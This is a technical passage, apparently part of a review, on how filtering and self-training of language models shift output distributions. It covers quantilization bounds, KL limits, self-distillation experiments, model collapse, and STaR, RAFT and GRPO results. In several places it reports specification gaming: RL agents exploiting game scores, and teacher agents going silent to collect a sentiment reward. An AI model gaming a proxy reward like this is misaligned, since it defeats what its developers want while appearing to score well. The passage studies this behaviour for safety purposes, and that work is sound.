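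The proof requires $c$ to be non-negative, so it fails when outputs have hidden benefits, which count as negative costs. Carey (2019) works through this problem in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. Suppose nine outputs in ten carry a benefit of 1 that the score misses, and the tenth carries a hidden cost of 9. The base model's outputs average zero, but a filter that keeps only the costly tenth averages −9. If hidden benefits and costs have no upper limit, neither does the loss, and Carey proves that only unfiltered imitation then keeps any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that fully general, autonomous tasks are like this, because an action's distant consequences may be very good or very bad. The probability of a specified harmful event can't be negative, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Filtering therefore preserves a limit on password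 disclosures better than it preserves a limit on how much worse the model is overall.

The factor can grow quickly when filtering is repeated within a run. Choosing the better of two complete 20-step runs has a factor of 2, but choosing the better of two options at every step has a factor of up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, because a run of individually ordinary choices may be one that the base model would almost never produce. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy, but it generalizes a version for repeated games that assumes independent costs.

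Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually filters complete outputs, so a single round avoids the problem. Expert iteration brings the problem back because selection compounds across rounds. Three rounds of best-of-10 amount to best-of-1,000, and the harmful output with a base rate of one in 10,000 could then make up 9.5% of the selected outputs.

### From the filtered distribution to the trained model

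The results so far apply to the outputs that the filter selects. The bound therefore holds exactly if a developer runs best-of-10 every time a user asks a question. If the developer instead trains a model on the selected outputs, the bound holds only if the model reproduces their distribution, an empirical claim that none of these theorems covers.

A model that only repeats training examples drawn from the filtered distribution has the same expected rate of harm as that distribution, so memorization alone doesn't raise expected harm. The actual rate depends more on chance, because most small training sets will contain no harmful example and a few will contain one that the model then repeats often. The main gap in the guarantee is generalization, since the bound doesn't cover prompts that nobody filtered.

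Carey tested quantilizers trained on recordings of human play in three simulated tasks. In each task, the score differed from the real goal. In a pinball game, for example, the score was the in-game score, but the real goal also penalized trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Carey ranked the recordings by score and trained networks to imitate the top half, quarter, tenth or hundredth. Carey then compared these networks with imitation of all the recordings and with reinforcement learning on the score.

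Reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers on the real goal. The top-hundredth quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. The theorem's conditions held only for pinball. The pinball result doesn't contradict the bound, which permits some loss, but it suggests that training error can matter as much as the theory. The top hundredth of 380 pinball recordings is only about four games to learn from.

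A developer can check the trained model directly, but checking for rare harms takes many samples. To be 95% confident that harmful outputs appear less than 0.1% of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 samples without one. For a rate of one in a million, it takes about three million.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail when the proxy reward is the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In this case, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost zero KL divergence from the base model, with a true reward no better than the base model's.

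Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A model that produces errors above 100 one time in a hundred raises its average proxy reward by about 1.5 and moves 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors above 1,000 one time in a thousand, it gains the same amount but moves only 0.013 nats. The movement needed for a given gain therefore shrinks as the errors become rarer and more extreme.

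A weak filter can't do this, because the first of those models needs a density ratio of 10,000 and the second a million. Extreme scores don't amplify errors either, because a pass/fail score has no extreme values and best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. An output that comes first because of a huge scoring error gains no more than one that narrowly comes first.

Another theorem by Kwa and colleagues is closer to filtering, since it covers keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted outputs falls back to the base's as the threshold rises without limit. This result is for a pass/fail filter whose acceptance rate approaches zero, so it can't be used to calculate the effect of a filter that accepts one output in seven. With independent errors, selection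 can't push the average true reward below the base's, because better outputs are always at least as likely to pass.

Real errors probably aren't independent of quality, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The score is exactly right except on middling outputs (within one standard deviation of the average), where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Accepting about one output in seven (2 nats) raises the average true reward by 0.57 standard deviations. Accepting one in 55 (4 nats) raises it by only 0.32, because overrated middling outputs displace the good ones. Stronger selection can therefore do worse than mild selection even when the error has no heavy tail.

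Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 generated texts were close to normally distributed. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found little. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised average reward by 0.03 while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence.

### When the base only approximates people

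In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise an objection that applies more directly to weak filters. A developer may trust people, but the base distribution is usually a model that imitates them. Suppose the imitator matches people except that, one time in a thousand, it takes an action they never take. The KL divergence from people to the imitator, which ordinary training minimizes, is about 0.001 nats. A fine-tuned model identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes takes the action they never do.

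Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. One such hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and pursue maximum reward from then on. It fits all the past data exactly as well as the hypothesis that people always behave normally, and its program is only slightly longer, so the imitator can't rule it out. An agent can therefore switch to that behaviour with only a modest, one-time increase in KL divergence. More training data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and it does so extremely slowly.

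Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, and the researchers capped its KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was apparently better than risking a real conversation. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons. A limit of 10 nats still lets an agent always do something that the original model would do in only one of 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 human teachers would stay silent like this.

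One round of weak filtering has a far smaller effect. If the model produced silence once in 22,000 samples and the filter always chose it, best-of-10 would raise the rate to about one in 2,200. But five rounds of best-of-10 would raise it to 99%, so the reply holds for a single round but not for expert iteration in general.

Even with one round of filtering, the imitator still differs from the people it imitates. If it makes a mistake one time in a thousand that people would never make, a filter with a factor of 10 can raise the rate to one in a hundred. Filtering human demonstrations instead keeps such mistakes out of the training data, because the base distribution is then human behavior, though the model trained on the demonstrations is still an imitation.

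Cohen and colleagues would replace the base model with the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the demonstrator assigns to it. If one of those models is correct, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something, and best-of-$n$ sampling from it would produce any harmful output at most $n$ times as often as people do. Nobody yet has a tractable way to approximate this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

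## Fine-tuning on a model's own outputs with no filter

To know what a filter contributes, a developer needs a control run without one. In the control, the developer samples from the model, keeps every output, fine-tunes on them with the same settings, and measures the change. Any capability gain or drift in this run did not come from selecting outputs by their results.

### Why the control should do nothing, and why it does something

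In theory the control has no effect. If the outputs come from the model with its own unmodified probabilities, the average direction of the training update is

$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_0(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi_0(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

Each output in the training set pushes its own probability up at the expense of the others, and on average the pushes cancel.

In practice the gradients from different outputs cancel only approximately. A finite training set contains some outputs more often than their probabilities warrant, and repeated passes over it pull the model towards those outputs. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even gradients that are pure noise produce sizeable steps.

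Developers also rarely sample from a model's unmodified probabilities. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, while one above 1 flattens the distribution. Top-k sampling discards all but the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ (a threshold, unrelated to the acceptance rate).

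Truncation of this kind is itself a filter, applied at every token. If the surviving tokens at step $t$ had a total probability of $m_t$, each becomes $1/m_t$ times as likely. At temperature 1, the KL divergence for a whole output is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{1}{m_t}\Big]$$

If the tokens kept at each sampling step always hold 99% of the probability, discarding the rest shifts the output distribution by only 0.01 nats per token. Over an output of 1,000 tokens, that adds up to 10 nats, as much as a pass/fail filter that accepts one output in 23,000. A training set described as unfiltered can therefore reflect far stronger selection than a mild outcome filter would apply. This selection favours tokens the model already gave high probability, regardless of whether the output succeeds.

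The safety bound for filtering also depends on the sampling settings. Filtering can raise the harm rate to at most $1/p$ times the rate in the model's outputs at the temperature and truncation the developer used. A harm rate measured at the model's ordinary settings may not be the right base rate.

### Apple's simple self-distillation

The best-known result for unfiltered training comes from Apple. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems, then fine-tuned the model on those solutions. They removed only empty responses and single-line stubs, and never ran the code. All six models trained this way improved on 131 later problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that sorts programming problems by release date.

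| Model | Sampling temperature | Truncation | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 54.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
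| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | none | 69.1% | 74.4% |

For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, pass@5 on hard problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the model had not simply settled on one way of answering.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by a conflict between two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after `if n ==`, one token is right and a long tail of others is wrong. At a "fork", such as the start of a function body, several continuations could lead to different working solutions. A low temperature avoids wrong tokens at locks but limits exploration at forks, and a high temperature does the reverse, so any single setting is a compromise. When a model is trained on truncated samples drawn at a high temperature, the truncation removes the tail of wrong tokens at locks, and the high temperature evens out the probabilities of the remaining options at forks. In a toy model with one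 fork and three locks on each successful path, training on truncated samples raised the best achievable success rate from 8.3% to 13.8%, although the sampling temperature there was only 0.9.

In one of several checks on this account, they tested whether better decoding settings could produce the same gain without training. Varying the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct only moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%, well short of the trained model's 55.3%. The trained Qwen3-30B-Thinking, though, beat the original at its best decoding settings by just 1.1 points. The paper gives these comparisons for the four Qwen models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers tested the original without truncation and the trained model with it, so part of that gain may come from decoding.

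In another check, they sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many that began sensibly turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on these outputs still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1%. Correct programs can hardly explain this gain, but it is less than half the gain in the main experiment, so correct programs may have contributed to the rest of the main gain. Training only on failed programs sampled at the main experiment's settings would test that contribution more cleanly.

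The gibberish result also fits the theory poorly. By the paper's derivation, a model that perfectly learned untruncated samples at temperature 2 would behave at any decoding temperature $T$ like the original at $2T$. Adjusting the original model's decoding temperature should therefore work as well as fine-tuning, but the best score from doing so was 43.5%. Either the temperature sweep missed a good setting or the gain depends on the model learning its samples imperfectly, which the derivation doesn't cover.

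Unfiltered training also caused drift. The 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on tests outside competitive programming, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% at writing shell scripts. Llama's score on a maths competition fell from 4.7% to 0.3% because it often answered with a block of code instead of a number.

### Self-Verified Distillation and the opposite result for code

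In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own solutions with and without a filter. Without the filter, the model got worse at code. They sampled the solutions at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95, and used the model itself as the filter. It checked whether it could infer the original question from the answer, whether the answer contained errors, and whether it fully solved the problem. Lee and Liang repeated each check up to five times, accepted a solution only if every verdict was favourable, and kept the first accepted solution to each question.

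Without this filter, Qwen3-4B fell from 45.1% to 43.0% on one version of LiveCodeBench and from 37.5% to 36.4% on another. With the filter, it gained up to 4.2 and 6.7 points, but these figures somewhat overstate the improvement because each comes from a different setting, chosen as the best of nine on that same test. The setting that did best on separate validation problems gained 3.9 and 4.4 points.

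Filtering did not always help. Sampling four solutions and running each check once left the model scoring lower on both tests than before training. In maths and science, unfiltered training improved the model on every test, and in each subject one of the strict filters gave worse results than no filter, perhaps because it left too few examples.

Even for the "no filter" condition, the researchers had already dropped outputs with unfinished reasoning or no final answer, which favours solutions that fit within the length limit.

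### What could explain the disagreement

The set-ups differ in several ways at once. The number of passes below assumes that each training sequence holds one solution.

| | Apple, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Apple, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Lee and Liang, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Coding problems | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 9,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
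| Passes over the data | about 8 | about 1 | up to 28 |
| Change on the newer LiveCodeBench version | +7.5 | +3.3 | −1.1 |

Temperature is the most obvious possible cause. When Zhang and colleagues turned truncation off, results depended mostly on the product of the sampling and decoding temperatures, and were best when it was near 1.2. Sampling at 0.8 and then decoding below 1 gives a product below 0.8. It also narrows the distribution at forks, where their explanation says training should keep several continuations open. But Llama still improved when they sampled from it at 0.8 with stronger truncation.

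The amount of training may matter as much. Lee and Liang used four times the learning rate and many more passes over the data, which gives a model more chance to memorize its own mistakes. Overtraining can't be the whole explanation, because the verified runs followed the same recipe and improved. But it may do harm only when many of the solutions are wrong, in which case the filter helps partly by limiting the damage from overtraining.

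The problems also differ. Apple trained and tested on competitive programming, whereas Lee and Liang's questions included code golf, where the aim is to write the shortest possible program. A fall of one or two points on a test this small is weak evidence of harm, although scores fell on all three of their coding tests. The most informative experiment would be to repeat Lee and Liang's unfiltered run at Apple's temperature and learning rate.

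Other studies are inconclusive. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the theoretical control. It trained Qwen3.5-4B on the model's own attempts at software repairs, including failures, sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation. The model's score on 500 held-out tasks rose from 44.2% to 47.0%, compared with 48.0% after reinforcement learning with GRPO. Taken at face value, the control recovered almost three-quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning, but a score from one pass over 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points. *UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried Apple's method on Qwen2.5-7B, and the average score over six tests fell slightly. Coding improved slightly, while tool use fell from 61.8% to 55.9%.

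The worst result is for agents on long tasks. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), unfiltered training on 1,181 tasks cut GLM-4.6's average score from 0.405 to 0.205, while rejection sampling on the same tasks raised it to 0.421. Training a model on its own unmodified samples should not lower its score that much on average, so the recorded runs probably differed from the model's ordinary behaviour in some way, or the model overfitted to them.

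### Repeated rounds and model collapse

One round of unfiltered training may help or hurt a little. Many rounds are riskier, because sampling errors accumulate. Suppose someone fits a bell curve to 100 numbers by maximum likelihood, draws 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, and fits again. The variance shrinks by 1% per round on average, so after 100 rounds its expected value is 37% of the original. Rare outputs can disappear sooner. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 samples, and a model that exactly reproduced those samples would never generate it again.

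Researchers call this degradation model collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for Gaussian models that when synthetic data replace the real data in every round, the expected distance from the original distribution approaches its maximum. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that repeated training on synthetic data strengthened skills Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had and weakened those it was poor at.

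*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies that found collapse is milder when developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. Theoretical work cited in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* shows that the error can then stay bounded. Intuitively, each round's new samples make up a smaller share of a growing pool, so each round adds less error than the last.

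*Context Collapse* (2026) describes an apparently contrary result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data causes "strong model collapse". Collapse there means that error stops falling as the dataset grows, which can happen even if error never explodes. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a different definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, even if it is no longer getting worse.

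These theorems don't apply directly to expert iteration, because an accurate filter adds outside information every round. Sampling error still accumulates there, so the filter may not cause all of the loss of variety that models show under repeated filtering.

### How much credit the filter deserves

The filter's contribution is the score after filtered training minus the score after unfiltered training, so the starting score isn't needed to calculate it. Two further papers report both scores, though neither uses plain imitation. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B revised its own attempts at Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and then trained on the revisions. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a copy of the model, given a generated answer and its rationale, guided the training.

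| Source and task | Change without filter (points) | Change with filter (points) | Added by the filter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Liang, maths | +2.4 | +8.4 | 6.0 |
| Lee and Liang, science | +3.3 | +5.6 | 2.3 |
| Lee and Liang, code | −1.6 | +4.2 | 5.8 |
| *Self-Distillation Zero*, Countdown | +11.9 | +22.0 | 10.1 |
| *On-Policy Self-Training*, average | +5.2 | +10.2 | 5.0 |
| *daVinci-Agency*, average | −20.0 | +1.6 | 21.6 |

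Unfiltered training accounts for between a quarter and three-fifths of the gain in four of the six rows. In the other two it lowered the score, so the filter added more than the reported gain. Without an unfiltered control, a before-and-after comparison can therefore overstate or understate the filter's effect, and the reported gain doesn't show which. Apple's 12.9-point gain with no correctness check is larger than many gains that developers would attribute to such a check.

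The control has to match the filtered run in its prompts, sampling settings, number of examples, training steps and decoding. A developer also needs to know how much scores vary by chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a model twice on 200 maths problems, with one answer to each and no training between the tests. The model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. They also trained a model on answers that agreed with its own majority vote, in three runs that differed only in their random seed. Its accuracy on competition maths changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points.

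Changes in behaviour also need an unfiltered control. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) attributes much of the decline in some misaligned behaviours to self-training without selection. Drift needs the same control, because the acceptance rate gives only the KL divergence that the filter produces, and temperature, truncation and overfitting can each move a model further than a mild filter does. If a report gives only a gain of two or three points from one run, with no unfiltered control, readers have no sound basis for attributing any of the gain to the filter.

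## How much ability filtered fine-tuning adds

Filtered fine-tuning has raised some models' test scores by more than 30 points and left others' unchanged. The largest gains were mostly in models that could barely do the task or often broke its format before training. Most of these studies compare scores before and after training without a control model trained on unfiltered outputs, so the gains they report reflect the whole procedure, not just the filter.

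### STaR: one attempt per problem

Zelikman and colleagues applied STaR to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with about ten worked examples in the prompt. Each round's training set contained the model's correct solutions, from one attempt per question. For the questions it failed, they added explanations that the model wrote after seeing the answer as a hint, a step they call rationalization.

| Test | Prompting alone | Trained on answers without reasoning | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
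|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (five-way multiple choice) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The fairest baseline is probably the model trained on answers alone, since its training used the same questions. STaR without hints scored 8.8 points higher than that model on CommonsenseQA and 4.3 points higher on GSM8K, where STaR took 36 rounds.

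STaR samples only one solution per question, so its filter determines which questions enter the training set but can't select among solutions to the same question. If GPT-J began with the same 3.1% success rate on the GSM8K training questions, the first round of filtering amounted to 3.5 nats, all from changing the mix of questions. The final model's training set included correct solutions to 25% of the GSM8K training questions, which corresponds to 1.4 nats.

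The addition experiments show how a model can learn from solutions it could already write. Without hints, GPT-J generally did badly at adding n-digit numbers until it was good at adding numbers one digit shorter. Training on the sums it could do let it solve some longer ones, which were added to the next round's training set. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

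Later methods, including ReST-EM, mostly dropped the hints and drew more samples instead. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) turned hints off for maths because hints made the results noticeably worse. They also report that extra samples did not reliably help, with the average score over six benchmarks falling from 75.9% with two samples per problem to 72.5% with five. That fall may be due more to the loss of hints than to the number of samples. The two-sample runs used hints on the four benchmarks outside maths, while the five-sample runs never used them. On the two maths benchmarks, where neither had hints, five samples did better by 2.4 and 1.0 points.

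### Yuan and colleagues: many samples, one round

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then sampled 100 solutions to each training question, rather than one, at temperature 0.7. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then trained the original pre-trained model on the human solutions and the kept samples together.

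| Model | Samples accepted | Selection (nats) | Distinct solutions per question | Test score, human solutions only | Test score, with filtered samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 53% | 0.63 | 5.3 | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 61% | 0.50 | 5.2 | 41.6% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 63% | 0.47 | 5.3 | 43.0% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 72% | 0.33 | 5.3 | 50.0% | 54.8% |
| LLaMA-33B | 89% | 0.12 | 2.8 | 54.6% | 54.5% |

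The nats in this table come from the overall acceptance rate and leave out the effect of removing duplicates. They also measure how much room the model had to improve. A model that perfectly copied a pass/fail filter's output would go from a pass rate of $p$ to 1 on the training questions. With $D=\log(1/p)$, the gain is

$$1-p=1-e^{-D}$$

That is 47 points of room for LLaMA-7B and 11 for LLaMA-33B. With that room, LLaMA-7B gained 5.8 points on new questions. LLaMA-33B had little room because it had largely memorized the training questions, but it still got 45% of the test questions wrong. The same filter would have rejected many more of its samples on questions it had not trained on.

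Drawing more samples supplies more data but doesn't make a pass/fail filter stronger, because the acceptance rate stays the same. The extra data also soon become repetitive. For LLaMA-7B, three samples per question gave an average of 1.4 distinct solutions, including the human one, while 12 gave 2.2 and 100 gave 5.3. Test scores also rose much more slowly than the number of samples. Three samples added about 2 points, roughly a third of what 100 added for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Keeping all the correct samples, duplicates included, did about as well as keeping only the distinct ones.

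Samples from other models helped more. Pooling the solutions of the four smaller models gave 12.8 distinct solutions per question and raised LLaMA-7B to 49.3%. LLaMA-33B reached 57.9% when trained on a pool that also included its own solutions. These larger gains are partly distillation, because many of the outputs came from other models, some of them stronger than the one being trained.

### RAFT: ranking over many rounds

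Drawing more samples strengthens the selection when the filter ranks outputs. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied best-of-n repeatedly to a LLaMA-7B chat model. In each round they drew n answers to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the answer for each prompt that a learned reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the current model on the kept answers. They stopped when the average reward levelled off, which took 15 to 18 rounds with n = 8 and 10 to 12 with n = 16 or 32.

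| n | Selection per round, at most (nats) | Average reward after training (0.77 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.25 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.33 |

Best-of-8 achieved 90% of the gain from best-of-32 with a quarter of the samples per prompt. Ordinary statistics explains some of this. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four samples is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 32 is 2.07 above. Best-of-4 therefore gives half the improvement with a KL divergence from the base model of at most 0.64 nats, compared with at most 2.50 for best-of-32. More generally, Pinsker's inequality implies that for scores in a range of width $B$, a distribution $D$ nats from the base can have an average score at most $B\sqrt{D/2}$ higher. This limit is 71% of the range at one nat and 100% at two.

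The best of eight answers from the starting model had an average reward of 2.91, but the model reached only 2.18 after all its rounds of training. A model that copied these best answers exactly would have reached about 2.91 after one round. In practice, the gains from repeated rounds of best-of-n training build up far more slowly than the theory for perfect copying predicts.

These gains were measured with the same score used to select the training data, so they don't show that the answers improved. In a small comparison on 100 prompts, human judges preferred the best-of-32 model's answer 40 times and the best-of-8 model's 24 times, with 36 ties.

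### What is lost by ignoring failures

As STaR's gradient showed, fine-tuning on correct samples maximizes a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this kind of method a policy gradient. For a single problem with pass rate $p$, the average update over fresh samples simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(y\text{ passes})\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\sum_{y\text{ passes}}\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla p$$

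This is the direction in which the pass rate rises fastest. Failures have a weight of zero, but a developer can make it negative by subtracting a positive constant $b$ from every reward, so that passes weigh $1-b$ and failures weigh $-b$. The average update is still $\nabla p$ for any $b$, because the updates from all samples cancel on average when every sample has the same weight, as in the unfiltered control.

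The choice of $b$ does affect the noise. On a problem that the model solves nine times in ten, filtered training gives every success a weight of 1. With $b=0.9$, each success gets a weight of 0.1 and each failure −0.9. GRPO similarly subtracts the average reward of a group of samples and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with one success, the success gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight samples pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero.

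The equivalence also requires samples from the current model. When the model trains for many steps on the same samples, the supervised loss keeps raising the probability of the same solutions and lowering that of everything else, including correct solutions the model has not yet tried. Penalizing a failure moves probability from one wrong output to all the others. Ignoring failures should therefore do little harm when samples are fresh and more when they are old.

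Two comparisons with reinforcement learning fit this prediction. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained two models on about 860,000 maths problems. Each iteration used 1,024 problems, with four new samples for each. The scores are averages over three maths tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
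| RAFT, correct samples only | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++, correct samples only | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce, reward of 1 or −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ reweights samples to correct for how much the model has changed since it produced them, and limits the size of those corrections. It used no negative examples, yet came within a point of GRPO on both models. It improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed around iteration 100 as its outputs became less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

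Training on some wrong samples even did harm. Xiong and colleagues found that Reinforce, the simplest policy-gradient method, improved most when they dropped the problems on which all four samples were wrong. The model had no correct sample to learn from on those problems, so penalizing the wrong ones mostly added noise. Xiong and colleagues conclude that much of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes from skipping such problems.

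*Is it RL or Data?* tested filtered fine-tuning on samples drawn before any training. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 192 solutions to each of 100 counting problems, and 41% were correct (0.88 nats). Training on the correct ones, with the best of nine settings, raised the test score only from 67.3% to 69.6%. GRPO used the same problems and the same number of samples, but drew them from the current model at every step, and reached 78.8%. On a subset of 73 problems that the model sometimes solved, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and resampling for filtered fine-tuning over three rounds closed 3.2 points of that gap. The experiment can't show whether the rest comes from GRPO's use of incorrect samples, its 300 rounds of fresh samples, or its higher learning rate. The paper also cites work in which penalizing wrong samples alone often matched GRPO.

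Even the small gains from filtering may not reflect better counting. When the model sampled tokens randomly instead of always choosing the most probable one, filtered training raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. A control run that rewarded the model for stating any final answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to 60.3%.

### Why hard problems carry most of the effect

Training can raise a model's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points on a problem it already solves 90% of the time, but by up to 90 points on one it solves 10% of the time. In *Is it RL or Data?*, 85% of GRPO's improvement on the mixed problem set came from the hardest third of the test, where accuracy rose from 29% to 58%. Filtered training left accuracy on those problems at 30% or below.

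The filtered training set explains part of this. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples, or 7%. The gradient has the same bias. Suppose one parameter controls the log-odds of solving a problem. When the developer keeps every correct sample, the update is $\nabla p=p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a problem that the model solves half the time and 0.01 for one that it solves once in a hundred tries. If the developer instead keeps the same number of correct samples for every problem, the update becomes

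$$\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\nabla\log p=1-p$$

The push is then greatest on the hardest problems, although finding each correct sample for them may take a hundred tries.

Removing the problems that the model always or never solves doesn't fix the imbalance, because the remaining problems still supply samples in proportion to how easy they are. In *Is it RL or Data?*, removing them left the filtered model 2.7 points lower, which is close to the variation from re-running the same test on another machine.

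Repeated rounds don't correct the imbalance between easy and hard questions. Koh and colleagues found that over the first ten rounds on a set of science questions, ordinary STaR trained on each easy question 10 to 13 times and on each hard one once or twice. Across six datasets, 91% of the questions in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

AdaSTaR samples the questions it has gone longest without sampling, and breaks ties in favour of those with the lowest recent pass rate. It also returns to easier questions more often while the model is weak. AdaSTaR raised the average score over the six benchmarks from 75.9% to 77.8%, and cut training computation by 59% on average compared with the most accurate alternative. Each method is scored on its best round, so the absolute scores are probably a little high.

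Without the return to easier questions, the average fell to 68.3%. About three-quarters of that fall came from one causal-reasoning dataset, and on the other five the average was only 0.7 points below ordinary STaR's. Favouring hard questions also led to 9% more accepted solutions with a right answer but flawed reasoning, according to GPT-4o's grading.

### Software agents

Agents that repair software have lower acceptance rates and much longer outputs than models that solve maths problems. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen2.5-72B ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 runs whose patches passed the tests, about 9% or 2.4 nats. One pass of fine-tuning on these runs raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, from 11.4% to 20.5%.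 Much of the gain may be better use of the tools, because the original model's main weakness was badly formatted commands and the researchers left turns that caused formatting errors out of the training loss. Reinforcement learning with fresh runs then raised the score to 39.0%.

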